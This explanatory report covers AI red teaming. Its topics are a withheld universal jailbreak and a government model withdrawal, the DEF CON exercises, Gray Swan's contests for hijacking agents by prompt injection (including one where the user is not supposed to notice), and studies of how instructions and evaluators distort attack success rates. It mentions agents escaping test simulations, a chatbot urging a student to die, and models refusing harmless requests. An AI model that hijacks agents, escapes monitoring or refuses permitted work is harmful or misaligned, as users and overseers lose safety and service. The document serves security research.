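In July, after Fable 5 had returned, Pliny said that he had a universal jailbreak but wouldn't publish it. Testers usually keep a jailbreak secret so that criminals can't use it, but Pliny cited the political climate and his fear of "more model bans", in which the government might take a model away from everyone.

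Because Pliny kept the method to himself, outsiders couldn't check whether it worked. Anthropic had said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. FAR.AI's automated tests in July didn't find one either, but they could have missed one that a skilled person found by hand. Withholding the method also protected Pliny from another public dispute over whether his jailbreak was real, so fear of a ban may not have been his only motive.

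It isn't clear from his reasons for not publishing whether he told a developer. He could have reported a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 privately through a HackerOne program that Anthropic had just opened. But a tester who fears bans might hesitate to use it, since Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks.

### Whether to report, publish or stay silent

For the early chatbot attackers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, the worst likely result of posting a jailbreak was that it stopped working and the chatbot became duller. A tester who finds a flaw in a leading model now has to consider that reporting it might cause other people to lose access to the model.

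This gives some testers a reason to stay silent. Testers who use the models for their own work or think the government would overreact are the most likely to do so, and they may include some of the most skilled. But Pliny's statement is direct evidence of this fear in only one person, and testers who stay silent are hard to count.

For others, the episode makes reporting more attractive. Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor, but within three weeks it had trained a classifier to block the bypass. A tester who thinks a developer is ignoring a serious flaw may conclude that officials can get it fixed. Anthropic has also created a team to monitor its main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock, which should make it easier to get the company's attention without contacting the White House.

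A company could misuse this power against a competitor by reporting a weak jailbreak and letting officials assume the worst. Amazon is an unlikely example because it had a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, though some of its employees joked that their company had "snitched". But a rival would gain if another company's best model were withdrawn, even for a few weeks. Officials would therefore need to check quickly whether other models can do what the jailbroken model did, which would have been useful on June 12.

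Publishing Amazon's report might have let outsiders run that test too. Security Conversations, a podcast on which Moussouris appeared, spent part of an episode on why nobody had published it. While the controls were in force, experts argued about a report that almost none of them had read. A version that left out the exact prompts could have described the kinds of flaws the model found and how other models performed, without helping attackers much.

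Developers also have new incentives. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew models over narrow jailbreaks, companies would have to stop releasing new models. A company that fears a withdrawal may test more thoroughly before launch and respond faster to reports. It may also block many more harmless requests, or restrict outside testing so that fewer people find jailbreaks to report.

Companies will probably also consult the government before releasing their most capable models, even though the June order makes this voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't consult the government. One person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime." The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts,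 the government can suspend American developers' flagship products with little notice.

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that requires a transparent and fair process. Such a law could also help testers by stating what evidence officials need, how long a developer has to respond, and when a flaw is serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. Someone in Pliny's position could then judge whether reporting a jailbreak was more likely to get the flaw fixed or the model withdrawn.

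## From probing to organized red teaming: the Gray Swan Arena

Pliny had to decide alone what to test, whom to tell and how much to publish. In organized red teaming, the testers and the developer agree on most of this beforehand. The first large public red-teaming exercise for language models took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas.

Computer hackers had taken much longer to move from unwelcome probing to authorized work. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the press and governments portrayed hackers as criminals in the 1980s. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker group L0pht to testify about computer security, and by the early 2010s companies such as Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report flaws. AI companies could copy these arrangements instead of inventing their own.

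### The DEF CON exercise of August 2023

A White House statement, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), called the event the first public assessment of its kind. The organizers were SeedAI, Humane Intelligence and the AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists. Eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied models.

Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people took part over two and a half days. Each had 50 minutes on a borrowed laptop to complete as many of 21 tasks as possible. The tasks included extracting the fake credit card number and getting a model to claim to be human, invent a law, make an arithmetic mistake, or say that some groups of people are worth less than others. The top three scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.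 The winner, a Stanford student named Cody Ho, said, much as the early hobbyists had, that learning how attacks worked was important but also "just really fun for me".

According to the organizers' data in *Generative Red Team Challenge*, participants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 results for grading. Graders accepted 2,702 of them, or about 42%, so roughly 15.5% of all conversations led to an accepted result. Neither percentage measures how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, because participants were trying to cause failures and submitted only the attempts they thought had worked.

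Success depended heavily on the task. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that graders accepted 76% of submissions for faulty math and 61% for made-up places. They accepted only 24% of submissions meant to show a model calling a group of people less valuable, and 20% of those meant to show it excusing human rights abuses. One well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts.

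News outlets drew nearly opposite conclusions from these results. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) suggested that the attackers were winning. ITPro Today concluded that chatbots were hard to trick into breaking their rules but easy to lead into error. The second conclusion fits the differences between tasks better, although more than half of the submissions for the credit card task also succeeded.

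Participants often got chatbots to make false statements just by asking a question that contained a mistake. When one participant asked how Qatar being the biggest producer of iron affected the world economy, a chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Qatar isn't a significant producer of iron. Someone who believed it was could have asked the same question and got the same answer, so an exercise meant to induce failures also revealed one that can happen when nobody is trying to cause it.

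According to the organizers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from normal use. The organizers also explained that the results were little help to anyone choosing a chatbot, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others systems with extra layers of protection, and the released conversations didn't identify the company.

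The 2024 exercise at DEF CON was more like a bug bounty. Participants tested one openly available model, OLMo, against the claims in its documentation and reported any behavior that fell outside them. *To Err is AI* (2024) says 495 participants wrote 200 reports and earned $7,400. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the event "less flashy and more procedural" than the first.

### From a contest to a permanent arena

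Computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University founded Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. The company began its first public contest on September 7, 2024. According to Gray Swan (2024), 631 people made 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, said that testers could often jailbreak openly available Chinese models within minutes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever testers could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

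On October 28, 2024, Gray Swan turned the contest into a permanent website, the Gray Swan Arena. One of its first challenges offered $1,000 in bounties for revealing the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o1. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had sent warnings to people who seemed to be trying the same thing on their own accounts.

The contests soon moved from chatbots to agents. In March and April 2025, participants tried to make 22 models carry out 44 kinds of harmful behavior. Gray Swan hid the models' names from them during the contest. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded 62,000 times, or about once in 29 tries. The UK AI Security Institute helped pay for the contest and reviewed participants' appeals against the automated judging.

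That success rate was low, but a patient attacker could still expect to succeed. Andy Zou of Gray Swan describes tests of 50 agents in which attackers eventually beat all of them (Zou 2025, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*). Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, so a developer can learn from attacks on a competitor's model.

In a later contest on prompt injection, participants had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reported in March 2026 that 464 people had launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, none of which withstood every attack.

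### The relaunch of October 2026

Gray Swan opened a redesigned Arena on October 20, 2026, with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections that hijack agents. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week through November 2.

The agents work in simulated environments, so contestants can attack them without harming real people or computers. An agent that escaped the simulation could cause real harm, so Gray Swan and outside testers look for ways out before a contest, and the company monitors the agents during it. Fredrikson told Kahn that his staff watch for signs that an agent has escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

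Contestants must also control each AI agent they use in a test, and Gray Swan bans anyone it catches ignoring an agent that does things it shouldn't. The rule lets the company hold someone responsible and discourages people from leaving an agent to run attacks unattended.

The public Arena offers only models with their safeguards in place. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for leading AI companies, sometimes with models that have no safeguards. It vets participants in the private arenas and has them sign nondisclosure agreements. Limiting access to a model without safeguards makes sense because it may give dangerous answers to anyone who asks.

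### Why Fredrikson says fewer people can do the work

In 2024 a person could do well in the Arena just by being good with words. The best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more preparation, because the tester may have to plant text on a web page or post an image in a forum and then get the agent to come across it. Setting up the test also requires more technical skill. Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to test leading models.

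The evidence for this is mostly his own impression. About 15,000 people had joined the Arena's channel on Discord, a chat service, and that number hasn't fallen. Fredrikson says it would have if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep people interested. Gray Swan claims more than 23,000 testers in *Test Safety at Scale*, a page addressed to model developers. But either figure could stay high even if fewer people could hijack a well-defended agent.

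Fredrikson also thinks a student with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new Arena has beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route to paid testing work for top performers. By June 2025, Gray Swan had hired more than ten participants as contractors and several as full-time employees, and had paid out over $370,000. Divided among 15,000 people, that would be about $25 each, so most participants must have had some other reason to take part.

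Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this story. If skilled testers are scarce, a company that recruits and trains them is more valuable. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that the company has raised $40 million from investors. It also sells software that attacks AI systems automatically and software that protects them while they run, so it can gain customers when people learn how easily attackers hijack agents.

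Gray Swan tells its customers, who are model developers, that they can cite the Arena's findings in safety reports and submissions to regulators. Developers presumably want their models to look safe in those documents. One of the company's founders, Zico Kolter, also sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. These ties don't show that any result is wrong, but they make outside judges useful. In the 2025 contest, British officials decided the disputed cases and the US government's AI safety institute helped with the judging.

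### What testers gain and what they give up

The most obvious benefit of organized red teaming is that participants have permission to test. Participants at DEF CON used laptops and a testing platform that the organizers supplied, so they didn't have to risk their own accounts. Marco Figueroa tested o1 without such protection and feared that OpenAI would ban him for it.

The organizers also define what counts as a failure before anyone starts, so testers don't have to argue with the developer about whether an unpleasant answer broke a rule. Findings are easier to follow up, too. Google's bounty staff struggled to reproduce many reports about language models, while Gray Swan offers developers a way to reproduce each finding and a rating of its severity. Sponsors also have some reason to fix the flaws, since they paid to find them.

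In return, testers lose much of their freedom to choose what to investigate. Reid Southen investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarized artists because he cared about the answer. In a contest, he would have had to wait for the organizers to offer a prize for answering that question, and a company has little reason to sponsor a test that could help someone sue it. Singh and colleagues add that public events let people evaluate only systems that companies have already built. By then it is too late for the public to argue that a company should have built something else.

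Testers may also lose control over what the public learns. In a private arena, the nondisclosure agreement can prevent them from describing a failure even if the developer never fixes it. The public contests are more open. Employees of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, along with British and American government testers, co-wrote the paper on the prompt injection contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Companies can evidently agree to publish unflattering results, although some of them helped write about their own models' failures. The DEF CON organizers had a similar arrangement, in which two of the companies provided co-authors for the report and all the partners could review it before publication, though the writers say they worked independently.

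### Whether red teaming is "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue that when companies or governments treat red teaming as an answer to every risk, it comes close to security theater, a visible precaution that reassures people without protecting them much. They reviewed 104 research papers and six exercises: the one at DEF CON and tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude.

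All six exercises found harmful or risky behavior, but none led a developer to withhold its model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually can't enforce it. Developers often didn't explain what they had fixed, and testers published examples of the harmful output in only half the cases. A company could then present the exercise as evidence that its model was safe. Microsoft red-teamed Bing Chat, for example, yet users were publishing its threats and insults within days of its release.

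The fact that no developer withheld a model is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company may have been right to release a model after fixing a serious flaw that testers found. The lack of reporting on repairs is a stronger objection, because outsiders can't tell whether a company fixed its flaws or ignored them. But Feffer and colleagues relied on public information, and they accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private.

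They propose questions for organizers to answer, including how much risk is acceptable, who will see the results, who is responsible for repairs and how to tell whether the repairs worked. A contest's rules can define what counts as a successful attack, but the developer has to answer the questions about repairs.

### Dramatic failures and everyday harms

Contests also favor failures that are easy to recognize. Judges can quickly check whether an agent gave away a password. They would find it much harder to judge whether a chatbot had made a lonely user more dependent on it over several months, and nobody could reproduce that in an afternoon. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users".

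The DEF CON data partly support this criticism. Participants held 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number but only 275 about false information on citizens' rights, which could mislead someone about how to vote or file taxes. But faulty math came second with 1,668, so participants weren't drawn only to dramatic tasks. They had just 50 minutes, which gave them a good reason to choose tasks that looked quick. Feffer and colleagues found that testers in other exercises with time limits also kept returning to subjects that easily produced harmful answers.

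Rumman Chowdhury, who helped organize the DEF CON exercise, drew a similar lesson from its results. According to ITPro Today, she thinks companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm users' mistaken beliefs.

Organizers can correct some of this imbalance by rewarding people who find everyday harms. In its 2025 contest, Gray Swan set aside $10,000, less than 6% of the prize money, for cases where a model refused a harmless request, a failure that ordinary users often encounter (Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*). In July 2023, the public challenge Adversarial Nibbler asked people to find innocent-looking descriptions that led image generators to make harmful pictures. Slow harms such as dependence would still be difficult to fit into a contest.

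### The defenders' reply

People who do this work accept part of the criticism. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts are effective. They try to imitate real attacks on complete products, which can reveal weaknesses that a test of the model alone would miss.

Defenders also argue that the alternatives are worse. Zou says fixed sets of test questions create a false sense of security because their attacks, unlike a human attacker's, don't adapt when a defense works. Even Feffer and colleagues found that, in all six of their cases, red teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. NIST, whose staff helped analyze the prompt injection contest, says such results can improve later security evaluations.

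The best reply would be evidence that developers have fixed the weaknesses attackers found, and there are some examples. Anthropic replaced its classifiers after outsiders in a public challenge found a universal jailbreak, and the new version held up better in tests. This is fairly good evidence that organized attacks can lead to stronger safeguards, although Anthropic reported both results itself.

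In another case, researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal text from its training data and notified OpenAI. According to Feffer and colleagues, the company made the attack less likely to succeed only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after reporting the flaw. OpenAI also changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks. The researchers weren't part of an organized contest, and publication may have put more pressure on the company than their private report had.

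Fredrikson says AI companies have made their models substantially more robust since the Arena's first contest. Expert testers now need longer to break some models, which fits that claim. But companies have also changed their training and filters for other reasons, so the improvement doesn't show how much the contests contributed.

Some developers now build repairs into the testing process. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes current red teaming as a bottleneck because it can't keep up with new models. OpenAI trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to attack its other models so that the company can find and fix flaws before wider deployment. The training used self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing against each other. This approach links each attack to a repair much more directly than an annual contest can, but the attacks and repairs stay inside the company.

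## What a successful attack shows: two studies of instructions and scoring

Testers usually sum up a contest or an experiment by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator, either a person or a program, judges to have produced the harmful result. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, it was about 3%. An attack success rate depends on how safe the model is, but also on what the organizers told the testers to look for and who judged the replies. Two studies from November 2026 measured how much these choices affect the rate.

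Even the word "attempt" can mislead, because many published success rates are based on requests instead, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Suppose testers send a model 100 harmful requests ten times each and get 50 harmful replies, spread over 40 of the requests. They could report that 5% of their 1,000 attempts succeeded, or they could count a request as a success if any of its ten tries worked and report 40%.

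### From human testers to automated ones

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) explains that testing by hand takes skilled people, planning and a lot of time. Researchers and companies have therefore increasingly used software to write the attacks. At first the software was a poor substitute for people, and OpenAI wrote in late 2024 that automated attackers often repeated known attacks or invented new ones that didn't work. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes "extensive use" of automated red teaming, with Gemini models both writing the attacks and judging the results.

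By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-Red, the model it trained to attack its other models, succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The comparison covered only prompt injections hidden in material the target model reads, and the target was an older model, GPT-5.1 (The Hacker News, 2026).

It is also hard to compare human and software attackers fairly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two reasons. People who enter open competitions range from beginners to experts, so their average result understates what the best of them can do. Software can also make many times more attempts than a person. The GPT-Red result is a good reason to automate this kind of attack, but it doesn't show that a company can do without human testers.

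Automated attackers have another weakness. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that software searches a fixed set of harms better than people do but can't identify harms missing from the set, so people still have to specify what to look for.

### What happened when only the instructions changed

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much that choice matters. They first collected 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with attacks written by people and 190 automated. They had searched for "automated red-teaming" by name, so these numbers don't show how common automation is.

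They found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text itself: its length, how specific it is about the subject, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The others concern the exercise, including who takes part, how long they have, what they earn and what they must not do. Some organizers asked testers to make a chatbot "behave badly", while others named a particular risk and listed its subcategories. Time limits ran from 30 minutes to two weeks.

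People and AI agents often get opposite instructions about limits. Organizers may forbid human testers to do anything destructive, but they often tell agents to disregard ethical rules, because an agent might otherwise refuse to attack.

Feffer and colleagues started with five real sets of instructions written for people. Four came from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and the fifth came from Kim and colleagues' study of South Koreans who faced stereotypes. An AI model rewrote each set to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of precision. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most precise one emphasized instructions for making a particular poison.

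This produced 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. The same AI agent wrote 100 attacks from each set, refined them with a published method called PAIR, and tried them on five openly available models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. After the researchers removed faulty replies, 20,812 remained. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

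| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Precision about the harm | 18.3% when broad, 16.1% when medium, 17.3% when precise |
| Length | 18.0% when short, 14.9% when medium, 19.2% when long |
| Examples | 21.7% with examples, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with definitions, 18.7% without |

More precise instructions had opposite effects on different types of harm, which the averages don't show. Greater precision lowered the success rate for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%, and for harm to autonomy from 19.2% to 15.3%. But for psychological harm, the most precise instructions had the highest success rate, 22.7%. Attacks on one of the targets, GLM-5.2, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, and only about 5% of the time when they were more precise. The researchers think naming a closely guarded subject triggers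 refusals. If so, an organizer could make a model look safer just by asking testers to concentrate on the subject its developer had guarded best.

Examples were associated with the largest difference, but the evidence that they caused it is weak. Only two of the five original texts contained examples, and only two defined harm. These texts differed in many other ways, any of which might explain the results. The researchers also measured length after the rewriting instead of setting it in advance. They did control precision, so the result for precision is more reliable.

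They then repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model whose name they are withholding until publication. More attacks succeeded when this model wrote them. Examples still seemed to help and definitions to hurt, but neither effect was statistically significant after adjusting for other differences among the five texts. The length of the instructions made no significant difference when the commercial model was the target. Precision was the only feature with a significant effect in every version of the experiment.

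Feffer and colleagues also compared the influence of the instructions with that of the target model. Changing the kind of harm the attacker was told to look for typically multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, which would raise a 17% success rate to about 20%. Switching between five target models multiplied the odds by 1.31, so the instructions mattered nearly as much as the target. But those five models had similar defenses. Adding the commercial model, which resisted far better, raises the figure for the target to about 5.7. The choice of instructions could therefore change the ranking of similar models, but it probably couldn't hide a difference as large as the one between the commercial model and the other five.

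All the attackers were AI agents, but people had written the original instructions for other people. A definition of hate speech might help a person recognize it but make an agent more likely to refuse to produce it. A person may also notice and pursue something odd that isn't in the instructions, as the early hobbyists did. The researchers say their simulations can't replace studies with human testers.

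They had hoped to test more commercial models. They emailed several companies to ask for permission, got no reply and left those companies' models out.

### Who decides whether an attack worked

The other November study, *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), covers how replies are judged. It reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five of the 76 had their own definition of harm, and 23 had none. Most of the others used a definition from earlier work or relied on an existing model to decide. A reader of such a paper may have to look up another paper, or a classifier's training data, to learn what "success" meant.

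Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of evaluator matters by giving eight evaluators the same 1,040 replies. They generated the replies by using an attack called GCG on each of two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, the collection that the papers in their review reused most. Ruyuan Wan, the first author, also labeled every reply by hand without seeing the evaluators' verdicts.

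The simplest evaluator looks for 37 stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any reply that contains none of them as a successful attack. Three others are ready-made classifiers: Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation. For the remaining four, the researchers asked GPT-4o to judge the replies, each time with a different prompt taken from the papers. Only two of these prompts stated criteria for harm.

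| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Successes missed | Failures counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, rating scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
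| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, rating scale, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The last two columns compare each evaluator with the human annotator, who counted 48 successes across both models. The evaluators' success rates for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, nearly all of which were plain failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the annotator considered successes.

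Two evaluators even ranked the models in opposite order. The HarmBench classifier found Llama-2 more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3, while OpenAI Moderation found Llama-3 more vulnerable. Both seem to have been wrong, since the annotator and the other six evaluators found little difference. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 of Llama-3's harmful answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation counted 32 of Llama-3's refusals as harmful, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier's result wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but a paper that used only one of these evaluators could still have named the wrong model as safer.

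The success rate also depends on which scores count as a success. One GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when ratings of 3 or more counted and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

Large differences between attacks sometimes hold despite these problems. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack called refusal-direction ablation. Its success rate was between 66% and 97%, depending on the evaluator, and was far higher than GCG's under every one.

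But two scoring methods can also give very different success rates for the same attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that use languages with little written material. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when an AI judge checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor giving a useful answer.

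*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators with human labels on two collections of replies. The best, JADES, agreed with people 92% of the time on one collection and 95% on the other. It splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, did worse. On one collection, people disagreed with more than a third of the successes it counted. The developers of JADES had made one of the collections, which might have favored it, but it came first on both.

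### A joke headline and a recipe for sauce

Some of these disagreements are mistakes, such as counting a refusal as harmful. Others come from different ideas of what an attack has to achieve. In an example from Wan and colleagues, someone asks a model to write fake news. The model produces a headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and adds that the story isn't true.

The model arguably did what the user asked, since the headline is made up, but hardly anyone would believe it, so it couldn't plausibly hurt anyone. An evaluator that only checks for refusal phrases would count the attack as a success because the response contains none. A classifier's result may depend on whether its list of harms includes misinformation, and a person may well call the attack a failure.

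Wan and colleagues therefore distinguish "instruction compliance", or doing what the request asked, from "harmful consequence". A model can appear to comply without doing so, as in their example of a model that agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce. Harm can also occur without compliance. Gemini's message asking a student to die was harmful, but he hadn't requested it, so a test of compliance would have missed it.

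In Wan's own labels, the standard for success depends on how serious the request is. For weapons or hacking, a reply counted as a success if it gave steps toward the goal, even if they wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the reply had to be capable of causing harm. This is a sensible compromise, because an annotator can't safely test instructions for a weapon, and a model whose instructions don't work now might later give ones that do. But a success on a weapons request doesn't show that the model could help anyone build a weapon.

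The study had only one annotator, and another might have chosen different labels. Wan and colleagues note that someone who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history. They treat the labels as one reference point and not as the truth.

The two Llama models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the attack success rates against them are weak evidence about the products people use now. The disagreements among evaluators are more likely to persist, because a better-defended model can still write an ambiguous joke. Feffer and colleagues' main experiment has a similar limit, since all five targets were openly available models and three came from one developer, Mistral.

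### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates makes sense only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each rate measures its quantity accurately ("measurement validity"). They compare violating the first condition to judging a new drug by how many patients survive two years and an old one by how many survive three.

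They found this problem in a paper that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG. GCG was scored on one final reply per request, but the new attack was scored on the best of 392. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance of a harmful reply on each would give a 98% chance of at least one, so the two rates couldn't show which attack was better.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by sending a Llama 2 model 160 requests from another paper, 50 times each, without any jailbreak. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the other paper had scored 88% with about as many tries, and most of the others had scored below 60% on Llama 2. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different judges, but a researcher who claims that an elaborate jailbreak works should at least show that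 it succeeds more often than repeating the original request.

Many of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Attacks on a model that answers such harmless requests will have a high success rate even if the model's safeguards work well.

A judge's mistakes can also create a difference where none exists. If *a* is the true success rate, the rate a judge reports will on average be

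(share of successes it recognizes) × *a* + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − *a*).

Suppose attacks on each of two models succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each model correctly. For the first model, it counts 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 38% + 8% = 46%. For the second, it counts 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 45% + 15% = 60%. The second model looks more vulnerable only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

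Such mistakes matter more as safeguards improve. On one of Mu's collections, even JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failures as successes. If attacks on a well-defended model actually succeeded 1% of the time, a judge with that error rate would report nearly 7%, and about six in seven of the successes it counted would be false. The problem would be smaller if most failures were plain refusals, which are easier to judge, but someone should still read the replies counted as successes before publishing the rate.

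### What "the model was broken" means

A single verified success shows that the safeguard can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism, because it doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed. If a model gives accurate instructions for a biological weapon, its developer has a serious problem even if it took a thousand tries to get them.

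A reader can't tell from the word "broken" how often the safeguard fails, how much work the attacker did, or whether another model would have done better. The reader also needs to know what the model produced, because some evaluators would count both a convincing fake news story and a joke about pizza as successful attacks.

To interpret a high success rate, a reader also needs to know what the testers asked for, how many times they tried each request and who judged the replies. Feffer and colleagues add the testers' instructions to this list. If publishing the exact wording would help attackers, they suggest describing the instructions along their thirteen dimensions.

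### What "no attack succeeded" means

A report that every attack failed is evidence only about the attacks tried. At the 2023 DEF CON exercise, one well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the trick might still work about once in 200 tries, since a trick with that success rate would fail 580 times in a row about 5% of the time.

Repeating a request can greatly raise the measured success rate. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak, none succeeded by any of their three measures. When they collected 100 replies to each request, half of the requests got at least one answer that their AI judge rated harmful. A search for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful, but some of the replies it counted were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

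Testers may also find no successful attacks because of what they were looking for. If their instructions mentioned only physical harm, finding nothing is weak evidence about whether the model manipulates people. And if they scored the attacks with OpenAI Moderation, which missed 35 of the 48 successes in Wan and colleagues' study, some attacks may have worked without anyone noticing.

A failed attack is more informative when the attackers were skilled, had plenty of time and could change their approach. NIST similarly says that tests for agent hijacking have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to each defense. The 1,700 hours that people spent attacking Anthropic's newer classifiers are therefore much better evidence than a single refusal, or even than thousands of old attacks that the developer could have prepared for. Someone with a new method might still succeed.
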